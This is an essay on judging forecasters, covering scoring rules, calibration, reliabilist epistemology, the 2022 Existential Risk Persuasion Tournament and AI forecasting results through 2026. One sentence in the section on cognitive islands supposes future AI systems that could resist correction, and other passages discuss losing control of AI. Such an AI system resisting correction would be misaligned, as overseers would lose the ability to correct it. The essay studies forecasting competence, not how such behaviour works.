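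| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 80% and 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Rosa | 95% and 5% | No | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Quentin | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Quentin does worst on both scores despite his perfect calibration, because he never separates the likely passes from the unlikely ones. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, sets out a formula that divides the Brier score into two parts:

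Brier score = average of (r − b)² + average of r(1 − r)

Here b is a probability the forecaster states, and r is the share of events that happened among those she gave that probability. The first part measures calibration. The second part, called refinement, measures how well she separates events that happen from events that don't. Rosa's score of 0.1825 is 0.0225 for poor calibration plus 0.16 for refinement. Her refinement is the same as Paula's, so her only fault is exaggeration. Quentin's entire score of 0.25 comes from refinement.

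Both scoring rules are proper, so a forecaster can expect her best score if she states the probability she believes. This would not be true if the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believed an event was 70 percent likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most over rare events. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it a one in a million chance. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8.

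### What makes a source of probabilities reliable

Dunn argues that reliability is calibration alone. In his example, one process detects a blue patch in a tree and assigns a 95 percent probability to a blue jay being there, which is correct 95 percent of the time. Another detects a red patch and assigns 70 percent to a cardinal. Cardinals are there 70 percent of the time, since berries are red too. Both processes respond to their cues as well as they could, yet their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. If the first process instead assigned blue jays only 60 percent, its score would worsen to 0.17, which is still better than the cardinal process's score. Dunn thinks it absurd to call the altered process more reliable, since only the cardinal process gives the right probability.

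Tang points out that calibration is not enough to justify a credence. A forecaster who knows that it rains on one day in five can say "20 percent" every morning and be well calibrated while ignoring the evidence in the weather data. Dunn replies that reliability is only one virtue among several and that such a forecaster lacks another, which the refinement part of the Brier score may capture. That is a reasonable way to use "reliability", but people who want advice about AI need both virtues. If a tenth of new technologies caused some kind of catastrophe, a person who said "10 percent" about each of them would be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything about AI in particular.

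Dunn also distinguishes reliability from a good record. Suppose, for example, that a professor lies to the first, third and fifth students who question him each day and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. By chance, Jane has always come second, fourth or sixth. Everything she has learned from him is true, but her habit of believing him is unreliable, because she could easily have come when he was lying. Dunn therefore judges a process by the credences it would produce in nearby situations as well as those it has produced. A good record is evidence of reliability, but it can be misleading.

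Tang gives the person's evidence a larger role. On his account, a credence of, say, 0.9 is justified if about 90 percent of the claims she would hold with that confidence on the same grounds are true, and if she has no fuller evidence that would lead to a different figure. Someone who seems to see an elephant, for example, should not ignore her memory of having taken a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants.

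This account allows for events that can happen only once, such as Charles Darwin's birth. Suppose Ida's biology teacher tells her that Darwin was born in 1809, and she is 90 percent confident of it. Darwin's birth has no frequency between 0 and 1 for her credence to match, so Tang looks at the other things the teacher tells her about Darwin. If about 90 percent of them are true, her credence may well be justified. Tang also describes a weather forecaster who makes a single forecast and then dies. If the forecaster would have been well calibrated had he lived, one might think his only forecast was as good as those of a colleague who kept forecasting.

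So someone could be competent to give a probability for transformative AI even though it arrives at most once. But an observer applying Tang's test would have to find other judgments she reached in the same way. These are easy to find in Ida's case, because her teacher has told her plenty about Darwin. A woman who gives 10 percent to losing control of AI may have used a line of thought she has used for nothing else, or the same general caution she brings to elections and house prices. The share of true claims might be very different in the two cases.

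In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) measures the reliability of a credence by its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. He is mainly interested in the credences people have before any evidence, but the measure can be used more widely. Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an average Brier penalty of 0.41, and a credence of 0.2 has 0.34. The most reliable credence is 0.5, because it matches the share of these situations in which it rains. If people lose control of AI in a tenth of the situations relevantly similar to ours, then 10 percent is the most reliable credence, whether or not they lose control in ours.

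Beddor suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it scores as highly as the person is able to score on that topic. Tang had already raised a problem for this kind of proposal. If someone knows that q is false and that p implies q, but cannot work out that p is false, her doubt about that obvious conclusion is not perfectly justified just because she can do no better. The problem is worse for competence than for justification, because a very poor judge of AI could meet Beddor's standard by doing her best. A standard for competence can't be lower for people with less ability.

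### Accuracy that comes from the evidence

A generally reliable person can still give an accurate probability by luck. Sosa and Greco ask whether a true belief is due to the person's ability, and Konek (2016), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, asks the same about an accurate credence. He builds on Sarah Moss's view that credences can amount to knowledge. In one case, Mary sees a man slumped in a chair and whispers to her daughter that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be asleep in another chair, out of sight. Mary's high credence is accurate by luck, just as the job applicant's belief about the ten coins was true by luck.

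Konek argues that a skilled person reasons in such a way that her evidence, as far as possible, explains how accurate or inaccurate her credences are. Konek rejects the view that credit requires a process that usually produces accurate credences, because someone with poor evidence can reason well and still have inaccurate credences. Suppose a patient has locked herself in her flat, and her doctor can only talk to her through the door. A skilled doctor will spread her confidence over several illnesses, so her credences will be fairly inaccurate whichever illness the patient has.

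He illustrates this with two doctors, Jim and Betsy, who see a man with chest pain. They have the same evidence, which doesn't favour any diagnosis, but Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating. To simplify, suppose the only alternative is a heart attack, and that Jim starts at 90 percent for hyperventilation and Betsy at 50. Tests then favour hyperventilation by four to one, so Jim rises to 97 percent and Betsy to 80. The man is hyperventilating, so Jim is more accurate. But if the tests had favoured a heart attack by four to one, Betsy would have fallen to 20 percent, while Jim would still have been 69 percent sure of hyperventilation. His hunch explains much of his accuracy, so he deserves less credit than Betsy.

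If Konek is right, a skilled judge of AI risk may have mediocre scores. The evidence about systems nobody has built is thin, and a person who follows it may end up with a probability in the middle. Yudkowsky would score extremely well if people built AGI and it killed everyone, and Smith will keep scoring well as long as nobody builds it. Neither score would show whether the man's confidence came from the evidence or from a conviction he already had.

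### One event, two forecasters

Suppose Uma gives a 10 percent chance to an AI disaster by a certain date and Walt gives it 1 percent. The date passes without a disaster. Walt had given this outcome 99 percent and Uma had given it 90, so the evidence favours Walt's figure by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

An observer who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now give Walt's figure a 52 percent chance of being right. If the disaster had happened, the evidence would have favoured Uma's figure by ten to one, but nobody could have used that evidence if the disaster had killed everyone.

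With many independent events, observers could tell Uma and Walt apart quite easily. Suppose each of them keeps giving the same probability, the events really happen 1 percent of the time, and the observers want evidence of 20 to 1. On average, each event adds this much to the natural logarithm of the ratio in Walt's favour:

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.10) ≈ 0.071

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, they need about 42 events. If the true rate is 10 percent, each event adds about 0.144 in Uma's favour, and 21 events are enough. These are averages, and luck matters a lot. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is about a two in three chance that none of the 42 events happens, in which case the ratio reaches 55 to 1. If just one happens, the ratio is only 5 to 1.

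Transformative AI is a single event, and dividing the forecast period into years does not add evidence. If Uma gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives within forty years, her probabilities that each successive year passes without it must multiply to 90 percent. After forty years without it, the ratio is therefore still 1.1.

Real forecasts can be even harder to separate. In the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite these figures as a sign of how widely such forecasts vary. If humanity is still here in 2100, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts'.

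### Whether anyone can detect an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster might support such a probability with similar past cases or with a tested theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. They have neither for AI, so the forecaster has to rely on her own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show whether she exaggerates small risks.

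Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, but they estimate that observers would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F score better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

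These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. One of them may then get an easier set, and that luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out.

The Brier case shows how much this matters. Let g be G's floor, here 0.01. When an event has a true probability p below g, G's expected penalty is larger than F's by (g − p)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is

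∫₀ᵍ (g − p)² dp = g³/3

The gap varies from question to question mainly because some of these unlikely events do happen. When one does, G scores better than F by about 2(g − p), because she had given it a higher probability. The variance of the gap is therefore about

∫₀ᵍ p × 4(g − p)² dp = g⁴/3

For F to have a 95 percent chance of finishing ahead, the total expected gap must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions needed is then

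N ≈ 1.645² × (g⁴/3) / (g³/3)² ≈ 8.1/g²

With g = 0.01, this is roughly 80,000, about one twelve-millionth of a trillion. The same method gives about 110,000 for the logarithmic score.

Most of these 80,000 questions don't help to tell F and G apart, because the two disagree only when the true probability is below 1 percent. If a tournament asked only about events in that range, about 800 questions would be enough. Such a test is feasible, but only about four of the 800 events would happen, so the result would depend on those few. A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare someone who puts a risk at 1 percent with someone who puts it at one in a million. If the two forecasters disagreed in this way about 300 independent events and none happened, the evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

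So we can in principle detect when a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but only by looking at rare events separately, because the exaggeration barely changes the overall score. G's floor worsens her Brier score by an average of only 0.0000003 per question, while being wrong by one percentage point on every question would worsen it by 0.0001, about 300 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that someone could earn an excellent score on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare dangers a thousandfold.

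The calculation is much less useful for assessing forecasts of extinction from AI. A tournament organiser would need hundreds of independent rare events that resolve soon, and would have to be fairly sure beforehand that they were rare. Extinction cannot be one of these events, and a forecaster who does well on plane crashes and bank failures might still exaggerate the danger from AI. Her results would support her forecasts about AI only if her skill transfers.

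Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high. One reason is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster infinitely for giving 0 percent to something that then happens. They think this encourages an unsure forecaster to choose a number near the top of her range. But a high number can be justified. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, her credence should be the average, about 0.5 percent. That is half the top of her range and about 50 times the bottom, and it is also the number she should use when betting.

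Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters might overestimate the risk because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. According to the tournament's report, few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. If their starting opinions explain their final estimates, whether high or low, then on Konek's account even those who turn out to be accurate deserve little credit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but it doesn't support a low estimate.

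A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, replied that people make claims about AI risk whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. The manager gave the example of two people who disagree about the risk. The first puts it at 10 percent and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The second puts the risk at one in a million and the chance of such an attack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the first would barely change her estimate of the risk, while the second would raise his to one in a thousand.

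The second person's numbers are inconsistent. He gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and gives catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if the attack happens. Together these imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the total he started with. But nobody could have caught this mistake if he had only called the risk negligible.

The example also shows how people who disagree about a catastrophe can test part of their disagreement. The evidence favours the first person's forecast of the attack by 80 to 1 if it happens, and the second person's by about 5 to 1 if it does not. Both ratios are much higher than the 1.1 to 1 that separates Uma and Walt. But the two people also disagree about how likely a catastrophe would be after an attack, and whether the attack happens would not settle that.

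The same reply includes a successful forecast. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Around the same time, some newspapers ran articles saying it would not happen. This is a good example of what forecasters can do with a war, but it is one forecast, and people remember it because the invasion took place.

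### When a correct bold prediction is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a surprising event can be a sign of poor judgment, even though people tend to admire forecasters who do it. They derived the result from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*.

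Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes Denrell and Fang's study of three years of economists' quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation. They found that those who had won fame by correctly defying the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period. Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. He said he got the idea from a jeans manufacturer in California who could not keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

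According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single striking sign predict them more often. So when an extreme outcome does occur, many of those who predicted it will be people who overreact.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an extreme event happens in one year out of twenty and that 20 of 100 forecasters are bold. The bold forecasters predict an extreme event in 60 percent of the years when one happens and in 30 percent of the years when none does. For the 80 careful forecasters, the figures are 10 percent and 1 percent. In a year with an extreme event, 12 bold forecasters and 8 careful ones will have predicted it. Most of the forecasters praised for predicting it are therefore bold, even though bold forecasters are right about 70 percent of the time overall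 and careful ones about 95 percent.

That 95 percent is not very impressive in itself, since someone who never predicted an extreme event would do just as well. The careful forecasters' warnings are more informative. When a careful forecaster predicts an extreme event, it happens about 34 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for a bold forecaster.

Scoring rules handle bold forecasters correctly as long as observers use the whole record. If one person gives an event a 30 percent chance every year and another gives it 3 percent, a year in which it happens favours the first by ten to one. But each year without the event favours the second by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, so seven such years cancel the success. If observers start paying attention only after the event, the person who always predicts a calamity will wrongly look like the best forecaster.

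This is a reason to be cautious about people famous for early predictions about AI. ChatGPT could write a school essay years before most experts had expected, and anyone who had predicted this looked wise. Frank, who always says AI will advance faster than people think, would have looked wise too. His admirers would need to see his other predictions, including the ones he and they have forgotten.

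But Denrell and Fang's result depends on extreme outcomes being rare. In the example above, if extreme events happened every other year, the bold forecasters would be right 65 percent of the time and the careful ones only about 55 percent. Fast progress has not been rare in AI lately, so some people who kept predicting it may have understood the field better than their critics. It is hard to be sure, because their successes are not independent. If a dozen correct predictions all follow from one idea, that larger language models will keep improving, they are closer to one success than to twelve, and they are little evidence of whether the person would notice if the improvement were about to stop.

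Early success can also change the forecaster. Denrell remarks in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) that luck often breeds more luck, since a firm that has a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. Someone who becomes famous for a lucky prediction about AI may get to know the people who build it, which may improve her later forecasts. The forecasts she has made since becoming famous are therefore better evidence of how good she is now than her earlier ones.

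## Whether success on questions that resolve carries over

A listener who consults a forecaster about transformative AI because of her good record infers that the competence she has shown on resolved questions carries over to one that has not resolved yet. Every use of a track record requires a similar inference, as when we judge Geraldine's next shot by her earlier ones. But her next shot will be much like those, while losing control of an AI system is not much like an election or a test score.

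A forecaster's competence transfers to a new question only if she uses the same skill on it and the skill works there. In Sosa's terms, she brings the seat of her competence with her, including her habits of weighing evidence and doubting her first impression, but not the situation she used them in. Similarly, a good driver who moves from dry roads to ice still has her skill but may slide off the road.

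The value of a record therefore depends on how often the same people have both competences. In a group of 100 forecasters, 20 might be good at short-run questions and 20 at judging transformative AI. If 12 are good at both, a listener who picks a good short-run forecaster has a 60 percent chance of getting a good judge of transformative AI, compared with 20 percent if she picks at random. If only four are good at both, her chance is still 20 percent, so the record doesn't help her. She could measure the overlap directly only if she already knew who the good judges of transformative AI were.

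### Fields where only an expert can spot an expert

This difficulty is worse in some fields than in others. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for identifying its experts and the field has no links to another field that has such a test. Nguyen thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples.

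In most fields, outsiders have some way to check whether experts are competent. Anyone can test a supposed expert at axe-throwing by asking her to hit a target. Few passengers could follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics is harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell a good result from a bad one, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode.

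Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, calls this last method "indirect calibration", but "indirect check" is a clearer name because calibration also has a statistical meaning. The method works because the engineers depend on the physics, so the reactors would not run if the physicists were badly wrong about how nuclei split.

Outsiders can test the products AI companies make, and working chatbots are good evidence that machine-learning engineers know how to build chatbots. But this success is not an indirect check on anyone's view about whether people will lose control of much stronger systems. Engineers don't need a correct view about that to build today's chatbots, which work equally well whichever view is right.

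Some questions that resolve are linked to questions about transformative AI. Researchers who worry that training could give a model goals its makers did not intend also develop ways to train and test current models, and outsiders can see whether those methods work. This gives outsiders an indirect check on the researchers' beliefs about current systems, and a much weaker one on their beliefs about systems that could resist correction.

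So AI risk is probably closer to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp than to a perfect island. In a swamp, tests and links exist but are hard for outsiders to use. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Outsiders eventually got a test of the financiers' judgment that they could understand, but only by losing a lot of money.

Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless on an island, because only novices need it and they cannot find it. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, since someone with fairly good judgment can use it to find people whose judgment is better. He worries that someone with bad judgment will choose bad advisers, who will strengthen her mistakes and lead her to choose even worse ones. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

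This could easily happen with AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas also worried least. A worried reader may conclude that the sceptics have not read enough about AI safety, while a sceptical reader may reply that the people who read about it were mostly worried already. Each can use the same survey to justify listening to the experts she already agrees with.

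### Testing short-run skill and long-run views together

The largest attempt to solve this problem is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of extinction differed so widely. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, and that it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones. The tournament's organisers therefore asked the same people about both near and distant events, hoping to learn whether those who were accurate about 2024 would also be accurate about 2030, and later about 2050.

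The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, in roughly equal numbers. Most superforecasters had earned that title in geopolitical tournaments, where researchers had found that their accuracy lasted for several years. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions separately, and finally in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, and used a separate method to score questions that would not resolve for decades. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

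The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers in the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures showing that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists. The readers also quoted dropout rates of about half for the experts and a fifth for the superforecasters.

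By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
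|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treated each group as one forecaster and the four results as independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are not independent, because all four came from the rapid improvement of language models. The right ratio is probably closer to that for a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1.

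The two groups did the opposite on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI, where change was fast. This would fit if experts, like Frank, tend to expect rapid progress in whatever technology they study. But the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so these results don't show that any individual made both mistakes.

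Over all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster could therefore get a good score mainly by expecting little to change. That habit is useful in ordinary times, but it is poor evidence that somebody would recognise the start of a change as large as the industrial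 revolution.

### Why a zero correlation settles so little

The organisers then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with her estimates of various risks in the distant future. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

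This undermines arguments from track records, which either side might like to use. The best forecasters in this tournament were not the least worried, even though superforecasters, who have excellent records, put the risk of extinction lower than experts did. The more worried group did better on the four AI questions, but those four results may reflect a single correct guess about language models.

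The correlation is between accuracy and opinion, so it doesn't show that short-run skill fails to transfer. To measure transfer, we would need to correlate accuracy on short-run questions with accuracy on long-run ones, which nobody can do until the long-run questions resolve.

Skill can correlate with the accuracy of forecasters' estimates without correlating with their size. Suppose the best estimate of some risk, on the available evidence, is 3 percent. Ten skilled forecasters all say 3 percent. Of ten unskilled forecasters, five say 1 percent and five say 5 percent. Both groups average 3 percent, so skill does not correlate with the size of the estimate. Yet skill has transferred perfectly, because all the skilled forecasters, and only they, gave the best estimate.

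In that example, an observer could notice that the skilled forecasters agree with each other more. If skill transfers, accurate forecasters should usually differ less in their estimates than inaccurate ones, so it would be worth comparing the spread in each group. Closer agreement would still be imperfect evidence that skill transfers, because people can also agree when they share a mistake.

A second reason for caution is that luck affects the scores. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions comes from skill. The correlation we should then expect to see is

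0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed a real correlation of that size.

The long-run estimates may be unstable too. One reader of the original report pointed out that when the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested that when the report came out. If a person's risk estimate depends partly on the wording of the question, the estimate will correlate less well with everything else about her.

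The organisers also found that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. This could be reasonable, since powerful AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Or it may be because some people are more pessimistic than others. In that case, a participant's estimate of AI risk would reflect her temperament more than her knowledge of AI, and her skill on short-run questions might hardly affect it.

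More evidence is due in 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the probability at 1 percent and the median expert at 9 percent. The evidence will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he has not.

### Longer horizons and closer test questions

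Tetlock and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence about forecasts that took decades to resolve. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock had asked experts how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 2023 study compared those forecasts with what happened. To give the forecasters a fair chance, it looked at things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie.

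Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster with longer forecasting horizons on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. So, within a topic, specialists' advantage on short-term questions was some sign of how accurate forecasts would remain on long-term ones.

This is encouraging because it suggests that competence can extend over longer periods. But the specialists were answering the same question over different periods, about a world that changed slowly. A forecaster who moves from predicting next year's AI test scores to predicting the loss of control of AI changes both the question and the period.

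Another approach is to use test questions that are as close as possible to the real one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method for this in the 1980s and early 1990s. Scientists have used it to assess dangers such as the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Before asking experts about an unknown quantity, an analyst gives them about ten or twenty test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

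For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, about 2 out of 20 true values should fall outside her ranges. If 8 do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tests. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise capture every true value by making her ranges enormous. The analyst combines the scores for calibration and narrowness into a weight for each expert's answer to the real question, and can give no weight to experts who are too badly calibrated.

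Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that used the method. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of the test questions and checked them on the rest. In 26 of the studies, the weighted average did better than a simple average of the experts' answers. This is good evidence that performance on some questions in a field predicts performance on others.

Even so, Colson and Cooke were checking test questions against other test questions. Analysts must still assume that the real question resembles the test questions. This is reasonable for a volcano, because both kinds of question are about gas, rock and pressure. For AI risk, an analyst could write good test questions about the price of computing power or how often current systems disobey instructions. But to decide which of these resemble the question of whether people will keep control, she would need to know what keeping control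 depends on. The minister who wanted advice about the power grid had the same problem.

### What forecasters learned from 2025 and 2026

Since the 2022 tournament, AI has given forecasters many more chances to be wrong. In June 2025 the institute launched a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened, including his own forecasts as a member. He had expected more progress than most of the panel on the two tests in this table:

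| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most of the forecasters expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

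These results are a problem for the view that forecasting is one general skill. Superforecasters' methods work well in politics, but superforecasters did worse than specialists on AI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" for this reason. He writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematical questions, within the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. This miss alone would not show poor forecasting, since 5 percent events should happen one time in twenty, but the mistakes about AI keep going in the same direction.

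Forecasters have started to correct for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, first in the summer of 2025 and again the next spring. A 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half.

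When the same survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported a model that had nearly reached those forecasts, at 3.1 hours.

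Willingness to learn from such errors is a good sign in a forecaster and may be part of the competence that transfers. But the new forecasts have no track record yet. The median expert in the survey now expects AGI by 2050, assuming it comes this century, and the median superforecaster says 2047. Someone who has raised her forecasts after several surprises might now be right, might still be underestimating progress, or might have overcorrected.

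The institute's AGI question uses a strict definition, under which a system must beat 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But forecasters had to predict when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists. A panel vote is a practical way to settle a question that covers so many jobs, but it means that the experts' forecasts will be judged partly by the experts' own opinions.

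AI systems can now forecast too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that in Metaculus's latest comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

Picking the best systems mattered a great deal, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the organisers chose the ten systems for the spring comparison by their scores on questions that only the AI systems answered. If they did the same in the summer, the result is a small example of success on one set of questions carrying over to another. But the questions in both sets covered similar topics and resolved within months.

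AI forecasters make transfer easier to study. Researchers can ask one system thousands of questions, and so detect differences in skill that would take years to detect in a person. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred. Researchers at the institute are now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This could show how much accuracy a forecaster loses in moving from ordinary questions to questions about causes, but anyone using her forecasts would have to assume that the loss is similar in the real world.

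### Elections, aliens and steps along the way

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue briefly against all such transfer. In their example, a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start expecting aliens, because an alien landing is so unlike an election that we have no reason to think her skill applies to it. They make the same argument about extinction from AI, which they think is unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

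The example is also persuasive partly because most people think an alien landing this year is extraordinarily unlikely. If they put the chance at one in a billion, and thought the forecaster's announcement was a thousand times more likely if aliens were coming than if they weren't, they should still put the chance at only about one in a million after hearing it. So they could rightly ignore her even if they had a high opinion of her skill. Many people start with a much higher estimate for an AI disaster, and for them a reliable forecaster's opinion would matter more. But this does not show that any forecaster is reliable on the subject, so the objection still needs an answer.

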